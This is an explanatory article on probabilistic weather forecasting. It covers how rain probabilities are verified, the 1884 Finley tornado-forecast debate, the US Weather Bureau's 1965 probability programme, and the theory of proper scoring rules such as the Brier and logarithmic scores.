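# Probabilistic weather forecasting and the spread of its evaluation methods to economics, finance and insurance

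## What a probability forecast is and how it can be checked

Probabilistic weather forecasting assigns probabilities to uncertain weather events, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, where an older forecast would have been simply "rain" or "dry". Many weather services now do this routinely, and the United States has issued probabilities of rain nationwide since 1965. Meteorologists also developed ways to judge how good these probabilities are. Economists, bankers and insurers assign probabilities to future events too, and they use many of the same methods to check them.

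A categorical forecast, such as "rain tomorrow", names one outcome without giving its probability. A probability forecast gives a number between 0 and 1, or the equivalent percentage, for a defined event. *What Does Probability of Precipitation Mean?*, an explainer from the US National Weather Service office in Albany, New York, defines a "chance of rain" as the probability of at least 0.01 inch of precipitation at any given point within a stated period of 1 to 12 hours. A 20% forecast therefore means a one-in-five chance of measurable rain at the listener's location during that period. It does not indicate how long or how hard the rain will fall.

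Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, treats a categorical forecast as a probability forecast made with complete confidence. "Rain today" assigns a probability of 1 to rain and 0 to no rain, whereas "40% chance of rain" leaves a 60% chance that the day stays dry. Treating categorical forecasts this way means the same checks can be used for both kinds of forecast. But a categorical forecast cannot distinguish a day when rain is nearly certain from a day when it is only a little more likely than not.

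### One day and many days

A single day's weather cannot prove a 30% forecast of rain right or wrong, because it should rain on about three in ten of the days given that forecast. In *Verification of Probability Forecasts*, a set of teaching slides from Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, Ebert (2007) asks whether a 10% forecast followed by rain was a good forecast. Ebert answers that a single probability forecast is neither completely correct nor completely incorrect unless it is exactly 0% or exactly 100%.

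A single outcome provides a little evidence about a forecast. If one forecaster gave an 80% chance of rain and another gave 10%, rain favours the first by eight to one. But judging whether 80% was the right probability, rather than 60% or 95%, requires a series of forecasts and outcomes.

To check a long run of forecasts by hand, one counts how many of the days given a 30% chance of rain were wet, then does the same for the 10% days, the 50% days and so on. The statistician Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events to which he assigns a 30% probability occur in the long run. Meteorologists more often call this property reliability. Both words here mean agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

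Ebert examines a year of rain forecasts for Tampere in Finland. In 2003 the forecasters there gave a 30% chance of rain, one day ahead, on 41 days. If 30% had been the right figure, about 12 of those days should have been wet, but only five were. If the days were independent, chance alone would produce a count that low less than one time in a hundred. Rain fell less often than forecast at every level from 10% upwards, so the forecasts overstated the chance of rain. For example, it rained on 16 of the 24 days with an 80% forecast, or 67%. On three of the 346 days the weather refuted the forecast outright, with two dry days at 100% and one wet day at 0%, but the general tendency shows up only in the counts.

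Checking a forecaster's probabilities takes a long series of forecasts, because the share of wet days varies by chance and this variation shrinks slowly as the series grows. Suppose the chance of rain really is 30% whenever a forecaster says it is. Over ten such days, anything from one to six wet days would be unremarkable. Over 100 days, the count will fall between 21 and 39 about 95% of the time, and over 1,000 days, between roughly 272 and 328. Ten days are therefore too few to distinguish a good forecaster from a poor one, and even 100 days leave considerable doubt.

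Pooling forecasts from many places and seasons provides more cases to check, but it can hide errors that offset each other. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on 20 winter days, of which ten are wet, and on 20 summer days, of which two are wet. The pooled record shows 12 wet days in 40, which is exactly 30%, even though the forecasts were much too low for winter, when 50% of the days were wet, and much too high for summer, when 10% were.

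Meteorologists use the term "verification" for comparing forecasts with what happened. Economists call it evaluation, bankers backtesting and actuaries validation. *Forecast verification*, the online guide of the World Meteorological Organization's Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research (JWGFVR), applies the term "verification" to predictions of the weather, stock prices "or whatever". The guide gives three reasons to verify forecasts: to monitor whether they are improving, to find out what is wrong with them, and to compare forecasting systems.

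### Three forecasters

Reliability is a natural thing to ask of a forecaster. It is also surprisingly cheap. An invented example shows why.

Three forecasters give the chance of rain for each of the same 100 days, and it rains on 30 of them. The constant forecaster says 30% every day. The all-or-nothing forecaster says only 0% or 100%, and is sometimes wrong. The graded forecaster says 10%, 30% or 70%, depending on how the weather looks.

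| Forecaster | Chance of rain given | Days | Wet days | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 30% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| All-or-nothing | 0% | 70 | 10 | 14% |
| All-or-nothing | 100% | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| Graded | 10% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Graded | 30% | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Graded | 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% |

The constant forecaster is perfectly reliable but only repeats the climatology, the long-run frequency of an event at a given place and season, which anyone can look up in the records. Bröcker (2008) notes in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that the climatological frequency is always a reliable forecast, but that few people would call it informative. It doesn't help someone decide whether to take an umbrella on Tuesday rather than Wednesday.

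The constant forecaster lacks resolution, which is the degree to which observed frequencies differ between the groups into which a forecaster sorts occasions. It puts all 100 days in one group, whereas the graded forecaster sorts them into three, with rain on 10%, 30% and 70% of the days in each group respectively.

The all-or-nothing forecaster has resolution too, since rain fell on 67% of the days given a 100% chance and 14% of the days given a 0% chance. But the stated probabilities did not match those frequencies. This forecaster is also the sharpest of the three. Sharpness is the concentration of the forecasts themselves, which for a yes-or-no event means how close they come to 0 and 1. Because sharpness can be measured without knowing the outcomes, it is a weak sign of quality. Brown warns that it is easy to make perfectly sharp forecasts that are very inaccurate.

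Resolution and sharpness are easy to confuse, but an extreme example helps to distinguish them. A forecaster might give a 100% chance of rain before every dry day and 0% before every wet one. These forecasts are perfectly sharp and always wrong. They still have perfect resolution, because they separate the wet days from the dry ones without error, and a user who had kept a record could reverse them. A user with a long enough archive can often correct poor reliability in this way, but not a lack of resolution, because the forecasts never contained the necessary information.

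Ranking the three requires a single number that takes everything into account, and a baseline to compare it with. The baseline matters because some weather is easy to predict. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is nearly always right but, as JWGFVR points out, has little value. A skill score accounts for this by measuring the fractional improvement over a baseline forecast, usually climatology. It is 0 for a forecaster who matches the baseline, 1 for a perfect one, and negative for one who does worse than the baseline.

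We can use the Brier score as the underlying measure. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), so lower is better. The constant forecaster gets 0.21, the all-or-nothing forecaster 0.20 and the graded forecaster 0.138. With the constant forecaster as the baseline, the skill scores are 0, about 0.05 and about 0.34. The all-or-nothing forecaster was right on 80 days out of 100 but scored only slightly better than the constant forecaster, and would have scored worse with two more mistakes. Bröcker shows that there is no general rule for whether one forecaster's lack of reliability outweighs another's lack of resolution.

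The difference between the forecasters can also be measured in money. Suppose a builder can cover an unfinished roof for $100 a day, and rain on a bare roof does $800 of damage. Covering the roof saves money on average when the chance of rain is above 12.5%. A builder who follows the constant forecaster covers it every day and spends $10,000 over the 100 days. One who follows the all-or-nothing forecaster covers it on 30 days, for $3,000, but rain damages the bare roof on another ten, for $8,000, so the total is $11,000. With the graded forecaster, the builder covers the roof on 40 days and has rain damage on six others, for a total of $8,800. If the damage is only $500 each time, the three totals become $10,000, $8,000 and $7,000.

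Which of the first two forecasters is the better guide therefore depends on the user's costs. Following the graded forecaster costs the least in both cases, and a little algebra shows that neither rival would be cheaper to follow under any other pair of costs. The graded forecaster is reliable, like the constant one, and also distinguishes days when the event is more likely from days when it is less likely.

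### Why weather services were well placed

This arithmetic applies to probability forecasts in any field, but weather services had the forecasts to apply it to. In December 1973, Murphy and Winkler wrote in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* that meteorology was apparently still the only field in which experts regularly issued probability forecasts to the public. The 1984 review article *Probability forecasting in meteorology* called the field unique for its very large sets of probability forecasts that researchers had evaluated in detail.

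The first advantage of weather forecasting is that forecasts can be checked often. An office that issues one rain forecast a day has 365 forecasts and outcomes to compare each year. A hundred offices have 36,500, although neighbouring offices share much of their weather, so the number of independent tests is smaller. The outcome is also known within a day or so, while the forecaster can still remember the reasoning. In *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) consider this daily, worldwide check a fundamental advantage over many other sciences, because it lets forecasters test whether a proposed change improves their forecasts. They also use it to measure progress, and report that forecasts three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade, so that the six-day forecast of 2015 was as accurate as the five-day forecast of 2005.

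Either the gauge collects at least 0.01 inch of rain or it does not, and Murphy and Winkler note that a single probability therefore expresses all of the forecaster's uncertainty. Temperature is harder, since a full forecast would need a probability for every possible value. Gauge errors are usually small compared with forecast errors. The forecasts and observations both go on the public record, so a forecaster cannot leave out the bad days. Weather conditions also stay roughly the same from year to year, at least compared with an economy, so it is reasonable to group this April's days with a 30% forecast with last April's.

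Recessions, defaults and catastrophes each lack some of this. The United States has had only about a dozen recessions since the Second World War, economists can disagree about when one began, and statistical agencies spend years revising the data that would settle the question. A recession forecast, unlike a rain forecast, can also affect the outcome. If a central bank responds to the forecast by cutting interest rates, the forecast may help to prevent the recession.

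Company defaults are more numerous, and lenders keep records of them, but they come in clusters. A thousand loans that go bad in the same slump provide far fewer than a thousand independent tests of a forecast.

Probability forecasts are hardest to check for catastrophes. Suppose a model puts the yearly probability of some very large insured loss at 1%. Even if that figure is exactly right, there is about a 60% chance that 50 years will pass without such a loss. If the true figure is 2%, the chance is still about 36%. Fifty years without such a loss therefore gives an insurer very little evidence for choosing between the two figures, though the premium for that risk would be roughly twice as high at 2% as at 1%.

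Weather services also have few outcomes to check against when they forecast rare events such as tornadoes, and JWGFVR advises particular care with error bounds when samples are small. The difference between weather and other fields is therefore one of degree. Those fields have to establish how much of the method still works when outcomes are few, late or disputed.

Historical documents can establish who issued probability forecasts, when, and for what stated reasons. Mathematics can establish which scores reward an honest forecaster, but archives of past forecasts are needed to find out whether real forecasters forecast well. Experiments on people can test how forecasters arrive at a probability and how the public interprets it. Evaluations in economics, finance and insurance show how the checks perform outside meteorology. Citations are the best evidence of whether those fields learned the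 methods from meteorologists or developed them independently, because they show who had read whom.

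## How weather services came to issue probabilities

Weather forecasters were already quoting odds in the eighteenth century. Murphy (1998), in *The Early History of Probability Forecasts*, collects examples from that century and the next, correcting the usual account, which started with an Australian paper of 1906. Regular public forecasts began between about 1850 and 1870, when several countries founded weather services that could map a whole region's weather the same day.

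In the United States, Cleveland Abbe, the director of the Cincinnati Observatory, began issuing forecasts based on telegraphed observations in 1869 and called them "probabilities". He joined the new national weather service, then part of the Army, in January 1871 and was forecasting for the whole country a month later. Americans came to call the service "Old Probabilities". Talman (1927), in *Old Probabilities*, recalls that the name could also refer to the Chief Signal Officer, the soldier who headed the service.

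Readers could tell from Abbe's word that a forecast might fail, but not how often. Popik's *Old Probabilities (weather service nickname)* reprints a notice of August 1871 in which the *Daily Milwaukee News* announced that it would stop printing the forecasts. The paper found them inaccurate and too general to be of value, and thought an old sailor the best weather prophet. Forecasters continued to express probabilities in words despite such complaints. In New Zealand, Edwin (1906) signed an official forecast on 21 June stating that rain "is probable in all parts of the country".

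To check a forecast that calls an event "probable", one must first decide how often probable events should happen. Categorical forecasts seem easier to check, since one only has to count how many were right. In 1884 an Army sergeant made this count for tornado forecasts, and the argument that followed led to the first serious methods of verification in meteorology.

### The Finley affair

In the spring of 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps ran an experiment in tornado forecasting. He divided the central and eastern United States into 18 districts. Twice a day he studied the weather map and declared conditions in each district "favorable" or "unfavorable" for tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. When he published the results in July, he treated "favorable" as a forecast of a tornado and "unfavorable" as a forecast of none. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the three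 months of results into one table.

| Forecast | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%, with 28 correct forecasts of a tornado and 2,680 of no tornado. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. Tornadoes were so rare that correct forecasts of "no tornado" made up almost all of the total.

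Gilbert's remedy began by leaving those easy successes out. On 123 occasions there was either a tornado or a forecast of one, and on 28 of them there were both, which gives a ratio of 28/123, or 0.228. He then allowed for luck. Someone who scattered 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 occasions would expect to hit 100 × 51/2,803, or about 1.8, of the tornadoes. Gilbert subtracted these lucky hits from the top and bottom of the ratio:

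(28 − 1.8) / (123 − 1.8) = 0.216

The forecaster who never predicts a tornado now scores 0, one who guesses at random scores 0 on average, and a perfect forecaster scores 1.

The philosopher and logician C. S. Peirce proposed a different measure in November. He imagined that the record came from two forecasters, one who was never wrong and one who guessed without regard to the weather, and asked what share of the forecasts the first must have made. If this share is *i* and the guesser predicts a tornado a fraction *r* of the time, the two together correctly forecast a fraction *i* + (1 − *i*)*r* of the tornadoes (the hit rate) and wrongly forecast a tornado on a fraction (1 − *i*)*r* of the occasions without one (the false alarm rate). The hit rate minus the false alarm rate is therefore *i*. Finley's hit rate is 28/51, or 0.549, and his false alarm rate is 72/2,752, or 0.026, so Peirce's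 measure is 0.523.

The same forecasts score 0.216 on Gilbert's measure and 0.523 on Peirce's, mainly because the two men treated false alarms differently. Peirce divided the 72 false alarms by the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, so they barely lowered his score. Gilbert compared them with only a few dozen tornadoes. If Finley had raised 144 false alarms instead of 72, Peirce's score would have fallen only to 0.497, but Gilbert's would have fallen to 0.130. Peirce's measure therefore suits someone who cares mostly about missed tornadoes, while Gilbert's suits someone who also worries that false alarms will lead people to ignore warnings.

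The mathematician M. H. Doolittle added a third measure in December. It equals Peirce's difference multiplied by a second difference, between how often a tornado followed a forecast of one (28%) and how often it followed a forecast of none (0.9%). Multiplying 0.523 by 0.271 gives 0.142. A forecaster scores well by both catching most of the tornadoes and being right most of the times he predicts one. Doolittle noticed that a forecaster who is always wrong also scores a perfect 1, because his forecasts are as informative as those of one who is always right.

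All three measures treat Finley's two phrases as yes-or-no predictions. His forecasts score better if the phrases stand for less certain probabilities. If "favorable" means a 100% chance of a tornado and "unfavorable" means 0%, his Brier score is 0.034, almost twice the 0.018 he would have scored by forecasting the overall frequency of 1.8% every time. If they mean 28% and 0.9%, the tornado frequencies that followed each phrase, the score falls to 0.0153, which is 14.2% better than the constant forecast's. This matches Doolittle's 0.142 because his measure is the square of the correlation between forecast and outcome, which is also the share of the constant forecast's squared error that the best pair of probabilities removes.

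Finley could not have known the 28% and the 0.9% beforehand, and they might not have held for another season. On Gilbert's measure, his forecasts for June 1885 scored only 0.14. The counts were also uncertain, since Finley conceded that his 800 or so reporting stations were too few to cover the districts. Even so, he could use his maps to identify where tornadoes were more likely, but because his forecasts were limited to yes or no, someone with no maps could achieve a better record.

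Later meteorologists kept using these measures but forgot their origins. According to Murphy, Gilbert's first ratio reappeared as the "threat score" in 1949 and as the "critical success index" in 1975. Peirce's measure returned in 1987 as the "true skill statistic". In 1888 Doolittle also applied the correction for chance to Finley's own percentage, but he denied that the result had any scientific value. Meteorologists now call this measure the Heidke skill score, after a 1926 paper.

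### The first case for stating the odds

Two of the papers that followed the affair came close to recommending probabilities. In 1893 the German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen doubted that any single number could sum up the worth of a forecast, and proposed looking instead at the weather that followed each kind of prediction. For Hamburg in the summer of 1883, he compared forecasts made a month ahead with daily ones. Warm weather followed 17% of the monthly forecasts of "warm" and 14% of those of "cold", so the monthly forecasts were little better than guesses. For the daily forecasts, the figures were 77% and 0%. Köppen tabulated Finley's results in the same way. His tables contain the figures needed to turn a categorical forecast into a probability, although he used them only to judge forecasts already made.

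Nichols went further in 1890, judging the US forecasts by their value to the community. He saw that the probability needed to justify a warning depends on what is at stake. A probability high enough for a tornado warning might be too low for an ordinary forecast of rain. He thought phrases such as "rain is probable" and "rain is possible" were already a crude measure of probability, and argued that knowing the degree of certainty "increases the value of the information". Nichols had made the economic argument for probability forecasts, though without the calculations, 75 years before the national programme.

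Cooke was in daily charge of forecasts in Western Australia, so he could act on the idea. Hutchison (1980), in *William Ernest Cooke, first government astronomer*, records that he took up that post in 1896 and held it for 16 years. Cooke gave each forecast a weight from 1 to 5 according to how sure he was of it, with 5 meaning near certainty and 1 the barest possibility. Such weights only rank the forecaster's confidence, but they become rough probabilities once somebody counts how often the forecasts with each weight come true. Cooke's 1906 paper, *Forecasts and Verifications in Western Australia*, covered the checking of forecasts as well as the forecasts themselves.

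*Anders Ångström and his early papers on probability forecasting* (Liljas and Murphy, 1994) describes two papers by the Swedish meteorologist, from 1919 and 1922, that meteorologists had largely overlooked until the 1990s. Ångström discussed how to estimate a probability from past frequencies and how a forecaster might then adjust it by judgement. He used a bell curve to describe the errors in forecasts of the night's lowest temperature. He also characterised each user by a ratio, the cost of protection divided by the value at risk without it.

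Suppose the forecast minimum is 2°C, and past errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2°C. Frost would require the temperature to fall at least one standard deviation below the forecast, which has about a 16% chance of happening. A fruit grower who can protect a crop for a tenth of its value should do so, because 16% is more than 10%, but a neighbour whose protection costs three-tenths of the crop's value should not. A forecaster who has to say either "frost" or "no frost" will mislead one of them, however good the forecast. Ångström studied when a forecaster should issue a warning under uncertainty, and argued that an answer required estimates of users' costs and losses.

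At about the same time, farmers in the Pecos Valley of New Mexico were also receiving forecasts as percentages. By 1920 the Weather Bureau office in Roswell, which Cleve Hallenbeck had headed since 1915 according to Adobe Gallery's *Cleve Hallenbeck, et. al*, was issuing numerical probabilities of rain for the valley. Farming there depended on irrigation, and growers had to decide whether to pay for water today or wait for rain tomorrow. Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, suggests that Hallenbeck's account of the work may be the first description of recognisably modern probability forecasts, because the forecasts attached a number to a clearly defined event. Cooke's weights did not give numerical probabilities, and the older odds were not part of a documented routine.

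### Trials before the national programme

By 1922, the argument for issuing probabilities, the mathematics and a working example all existed, but the United States took more than forty years to adopt the practice nationally. Most of the evidence that forecasters gathered in between concerned doubts about whether an ordinary forecaster could express confidence in sensible numbers.

Stallard reviews the early trials in *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*. In Salt Lake City, during the winter of 1949–50, forecasters attached "confidence factors" to their predictions of rain and temperature, with good results. In San Francisco, after four winters of trials, H. E. Root concluded that experienced forecasters could give economically useful probabilities of rain up to two days ahead. Frederick Sanders ran a similar exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where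 forecasters showed skill in predicting a wide range of weather events up to three days ahead. Stallard's office in Philadelphia began a two-year trial in 1963. Computers were still too expensive for local studies, so forecasters used their judgement to set the final figure in most of these forecasts.

Three papers published in 1950 gave the trials some theory. Glenn Brier of the Weather Bureau published what is now called the Brier score. J. C. Thompson set out a "principle of calculated risk", which compared cost and loss much as Ångström had. Irving Gringorten derived an equivalent model to argue that forecasting and deciding are separate jobs. A forecaster who gives a probability does not need to know the user's costs, and the user can decide without knowing how to forecast.

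The first regular service of the 1950s to issue rain probabilities was the Travelers Weather Service, a private service owned by the Travelers insurance company, which began in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1955. The Weather Bureau did the same in Los Angeles in 1956 and San Francisco in 1957. Eight years later, the Bureau's headquarters took steps to extend the practice to the whole country.

### The programme of 1965

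On 10 June 1965 George Cressman, the director of National Meteorological Services, wrote to the Weather Bureau's regional directors to propose issuing probabilities. *Final Report on Precipitation Probability Test Programs* (Diemer, 1966) reprints the memorandum. Cressman argued that the Bureau should try to reduce its forecast errors, but should also tell the public how large they were likely to be. He thought verification statistics could do this in principle, but that most laymen would find them hard to use. He was "inclined to think" that the most practical way was "the language of probability". He added that the public would need educating first, and that some forecasters would need brief training.

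The Bureau's western region sent its stations detailed instructions on 1 September, defining the event as at least 0.01 inch of precipitation at the official rain gauge during the forecast period. According to Wilks, the national forecasts used the same definition and still do. Forecasters had to choose from a fixed list of probabilities in steps of 10%, with 2% and 5% added at the low end. The two small values mattered in the dry West. The regional office reminded its staff that where it rains on 4% of occasions, a forecast of 20% is five times the normal chance.

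Six forecast centres and 26 local stations in the region tried the system from October 1965 to March 1966. The regional office scored the forecasts and sent the results back every month. On average the local stations improved on climatology by 21% for the first 36 hours and by 6% for the next 36. Diemer concluded that nearly all the stations had become proficient.

The Bureau launched the nationwide public programme in 1965, but many people in the western states probably saw no percentages until the spring of 1966 or later. Wilks and the 1984 review *Probability forecasting in meteorology* both give 1965 as the starting date. The western region's instructions from that September, however, describe the forecasts as "not for public release" and defer a decision about publication until after the six-month trial. A memorandum of 30 December repeats the restriction for a second group of stations,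 although by then the region expected most of its zone and local forecasts to switch to probabilities after the trial.

The definition soon caused trouble of its own. A forecast covers a city or a county, but the 1965 probability refers to one gauge. Edward Epstein, a meteorologist with a strong interest in statistics, worked out in 1966 how far the chance of rain at a point can differ from the chance of rain somewhere in the area. He assumed that circular patches of rain fall at random on a circular forecast area. If each patch is *Q* times the size of that area, the two probabilities obey

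1 − P(area) = (1 − P(point))^*k*, where *k* = (1 + 1/√*Q*)²

For a broad weather system with patches 100 times the size of the forecast area, *k* is 1.21, so a 10% chance of rain at the gauge corresponds to a 12% chance of rain somewhere in the area. For small showers that each cover a hundredth of the area, *k* is 121, so the same 10% chance at the gauge means that rain somewhere in the area is practically certain.

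In 1968 Curtiss proposed that the percentage should state how much of the area was expected to get rain, but the Bureau's definition remained in use. Epstein replied to Curtiss that probabilities for a point served users better, and that a coverage figure adds no information if the forecaster means the same probability to apply everywhere in the area. He also thought expected coverage would be needlessly complicated to explain to the public.

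Curtiss had also asked whether people could base day-to-day decisions on these numbers. Epstein had treated that as a question about fair bets, in which a forecaster who says the chance is one in three should be equally willing to take either side at two to one. He was cautious about the new forecasts and wrote that, before seeing any verification, he would give a forecaster's stated probability about as much weight as ten past cases. From a forecast of 50%, he could conclude only that the true chance was probably between 20% and 80%. Ten more forecasts of 50%, five of them followed by rain, would have halved the variance of that estimate, and the programme was going to produce thousands of such cases.

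### The case for "rain" or "dry"

Many forecasters disliked the change, for reasons that Anders Persson describes in the Spanish meteorological bulletin Tiempo y Clima (2014). Persson, who started forecasting in Sweden in the late 1960s, is a convert to probabilities, so his account of the opponents' case is second-hand, but he worked among them for years.

They argued mainly that the public, and many paying customers, want the meteorologist to make the decision. A customer who hears that there is a 25% chance of more than 10 millimetres of rain has to decide what to do, and has nobody else to blame if the decision turns out badly. Forecasters also suspected that colleagues used percentages to avoid blame. At Malmö airport, they teased a colleague named Torsten for his "elastic" forecasts, which mentioned a chance of low cloud or poor visibility on days when the others promised pilots clear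 conditions. One manager at a weather institution complained that he wanted better forecasts, not an index of how wrong they were.

The first objection has some force. Few people have worked out how likely rain must be before they should cancel a picnic, and even professionals can struggle with such decisions. Scowcroft (1970) compared probability and categorical forecasts of fire weather in southern California over the 1965–67 seasons, using 336 daily reports. The probability forecasts were more reliable, but the trial also indicated that forecasters would need help with the calculations and that planners would need criteria for acting on the results.

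With a categorical forecast, the forecaster still has to choose the probability at which "dry" becomes "rain", and does so for everyone without knowing what a mistake would cost them. On a night with a 16% chance of frost, either categorical forecast would give one of the two fruit growers the wrong advice. Forecasters can help users who lack a threshold to find one, or add advice to the number. The American programme allowed for both, because offices appended the percentage to a forecast in words.

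The charge of evasion is weaker, because percentages can be checked against the record over many forecasts, whereas no one can say afterwards whether "possible showers" was right. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 50% every day will have a Brier score of 0.25, worse than the 0.21 he would get by always giving the climatological 30%. Stallard made the same charge against definite forecasts. In his experience, forecasters too often said "rain" or "no rain" when they could not know, and did so "to avoid criticism". He also objected to the usual compromise of "chance" and "likely", because some forecasters used "chance" for a probability of 50% and others for one below 20%.

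Persson soon found that low cloud really was a constant risk at Malmö, which lies on flat land near the sea. The pilots did not mind Torsten's elastic forecasts, and they could believe him when he promised clear conditions.

### Slow adoption

Other countries followed the United States at different speeds. Dutch forecasters were issuing probabilities operationally by 1982, the date of a paper on their results listed in a bibliography from the US National Severe Storms Laboratory. In Sweden, most forecasters at the central office were sceptical at first. Their colleague Erik Liljas brought in Allan Murphy as a consultant, and Murphy's lectures persuaded at least some of them that an honest statement of uncertainty added information to a forecast.

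The UK Met Office continued for longer to handle uncertainty without probabilities. When Persson visited in 1975, its forecasters left out doubtful details. This made the forecasts easier to follow and more accurate, but sometimes omitted important information. In July 1986 he watched the BBC's chief forecaster, Bill Giles, convey uncertainty without a percentage by explaining on air why a storm over the Bay of Biscay might hit southern England and why it might pass over France instead. By 1992, local forecasts on Radio Berkshire included the probability of slippery roads. One listener, a chef who drove to work each day, had learned over the years how those figures related to road conditions. Persson thinks the same familiarity explains why Americans are comfortable with rain percentages.

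Habit may explain the public's reaction, but it does not explain why the weather services waited so long. Epstein, writing in 1966, thought the evidence for probability statements was so clear that they would have spread much sooner if people had been surer how to use and interpret them. He blamed this uncertainty partly on the public but "especially" on the meteorologists. Stallard pointed to forecasters' fear of criticism, and Persson to a scientific training that taught them to expect a single right answer. All three men favoured probabilities, and each was explaining other people's reluctance. Cressman's memorandum is also limited as evidence of why the Bureau acted in 1965. It records the reasons a director gave to subordinates whose cooperation he needed, and most of those reasons, though good, had been just as good when Nichols wrote in 1890. The memorandum does not establish whether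 the deciding factor was the successful trials, complaints about missed forecasts, or simply a director who liked the idea.

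## The theory of scores that reward honest probabilities

When a weather service scores its forecasters, they have a reason to choose forecasts that improve their scores. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters often had to choose between ignoring the verification system and "hedging" or "playing the system". He wrote that it was often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to analyse the weather. Finley, for example, could have raised his percentage of correct forecasts in 1884 by never predicting a tornado. Brier wanted a score that would not influence forecasters in any undesirable way, and he thought this was possible if they stated probabilities.

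### Brier's score

Brier's original score adds up the squared differences for every possible outcome, "no rain" as well as "rain", before averaging over all occasions. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and it rains, "rain" contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and "no rain" contributes (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, for a total of 0.08. With only two outcomes the two contributions are always equal, so most later users count just one of them. This halves the score and changes its range from 0–2 to 0–1.

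Brier's example uses ten actual forecasts of rain or no rain, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, the best possible result for a constant forecast. Nobody knows the frequency beforehand, so Brier also tried a constant 20%, as if taken from climate records, which scored 0.44. On the 0 to 1 scale, the three scores are 0.095, 0.21 and 0.22.

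To see why this score discourages hedging, suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is *p* but states *f*. The expected score is *p*(*f* − 1)² + (1 − *p*)*f*². Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, rearranges it as

(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The forecaster cannot control the second term, and the first is zero only when *f* equals *p*. Someone who believes the chance is 70% therefore expects a score of 0.21 for forecasting 70% and 0.30 for forecasting 100%. The formula also explains the scores of Brier's constant forecasts. If it rains on 30% of occasions, always forecasting 30% scores 0.21, while always forecasting 20% adds (0.2 − 0.3)² = 0.01, for a score of 0.22.

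A score is proper if forecasters can do no better, in expectation, than to report what they really believe, and strictly proper if any other forecast has a worse expected score. The term apparently dates from a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy. Brier had put the idea less formally, writing that a forecaster who uses only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

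A proper score rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe, which is the *p* in the proof, but that belief may be badly wrong. In a longer series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier reports, it rained on only half the occasions when the forecast was 80% or more. Some of his colleagues at the Weather Bureau criticised the score when they first tried it. Brier thought most of them had either misunderstood it or been disillusioned to find how rarely they could predict rain with much confidence.

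### Why the differences are squared

A simpler score would be the plain difference between forecast and outcome, |*f* − outcome|. Its expected value is *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*f*, which is a straight line in *f*, so the best forecast is always at one end of the scale unless *p* is exactly one half. For a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70%, the expected scores are:

| Stated chance | Linear score | Brier score |
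|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The linear score also reverses the order of two of the three invented forecasters compared earlier. The all-or-nothing forecaster, who was wrong on 20 days out of 100, scores 0.20. The graded forecaster, who gave accurate probabilities of 10%, 30% and 70%, scores 0.276. The graded forecaster could improve this to 0.18 by rounding every forecast to 0% or 100%, but would lose the information that saved the builder money.

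An improper score can also mislead people who aren't trying to cheat. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), a technical report that became a 2007 article in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, tried six scores on 16,015 two-day forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast was a bell curve centred on the average of five model runs. Its standard deviation was the spread of the runs multiplied by a factor, and the aim was to find the best factor. Typical errors were about 1.55 times the typical spread, so the factor had to be greater than 1.

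The four proper scores were best at factors between 1.62 and 2.41, and the two improper ones at 0.05 and 0.02. One improper score was the height of the bell curve at the observed pressure. The other was the probability of a pressure within one millibar of the observed one, which other meteorologists had already used to assess sets of model runs. Tuning the system with either improper score would have made its forecasts almost certain, when they needed to be less certain than the model runs suggested.

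### The logarithmic score

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a different proper score in 1952, minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits. The penalty is 1 bit for an outcome given a probability of 50%, 2 bits for one given 25%, and infinite for one given zero. The expected score changes with *f* in proportion to (*f* − *p*)/(*f*(1 − *f*)), so it falls until *f* reaches *p* and rises afterwards. Many meteorologists call Good's score the ignorance score, the name Roulston and Smith gave it in 2002.

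A difference in this score measures how strongly the outcome favours one forecaster over another. If it rains after forecasts of 80% and 10%, the scores are 0.32 and 3.32 bits. The 3-bit difference corresponds to eight-to-one evidence for the first forecaster (2³ = 8). *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) also describes the score in terms of betting. Suppose a gambler divides all her money among the possible outcomes in proportion to her own probabilities, at fair odds based on a rival's probabilities. In the long run, her fortune will double per bet for each bit by which her average score beats the rival's.

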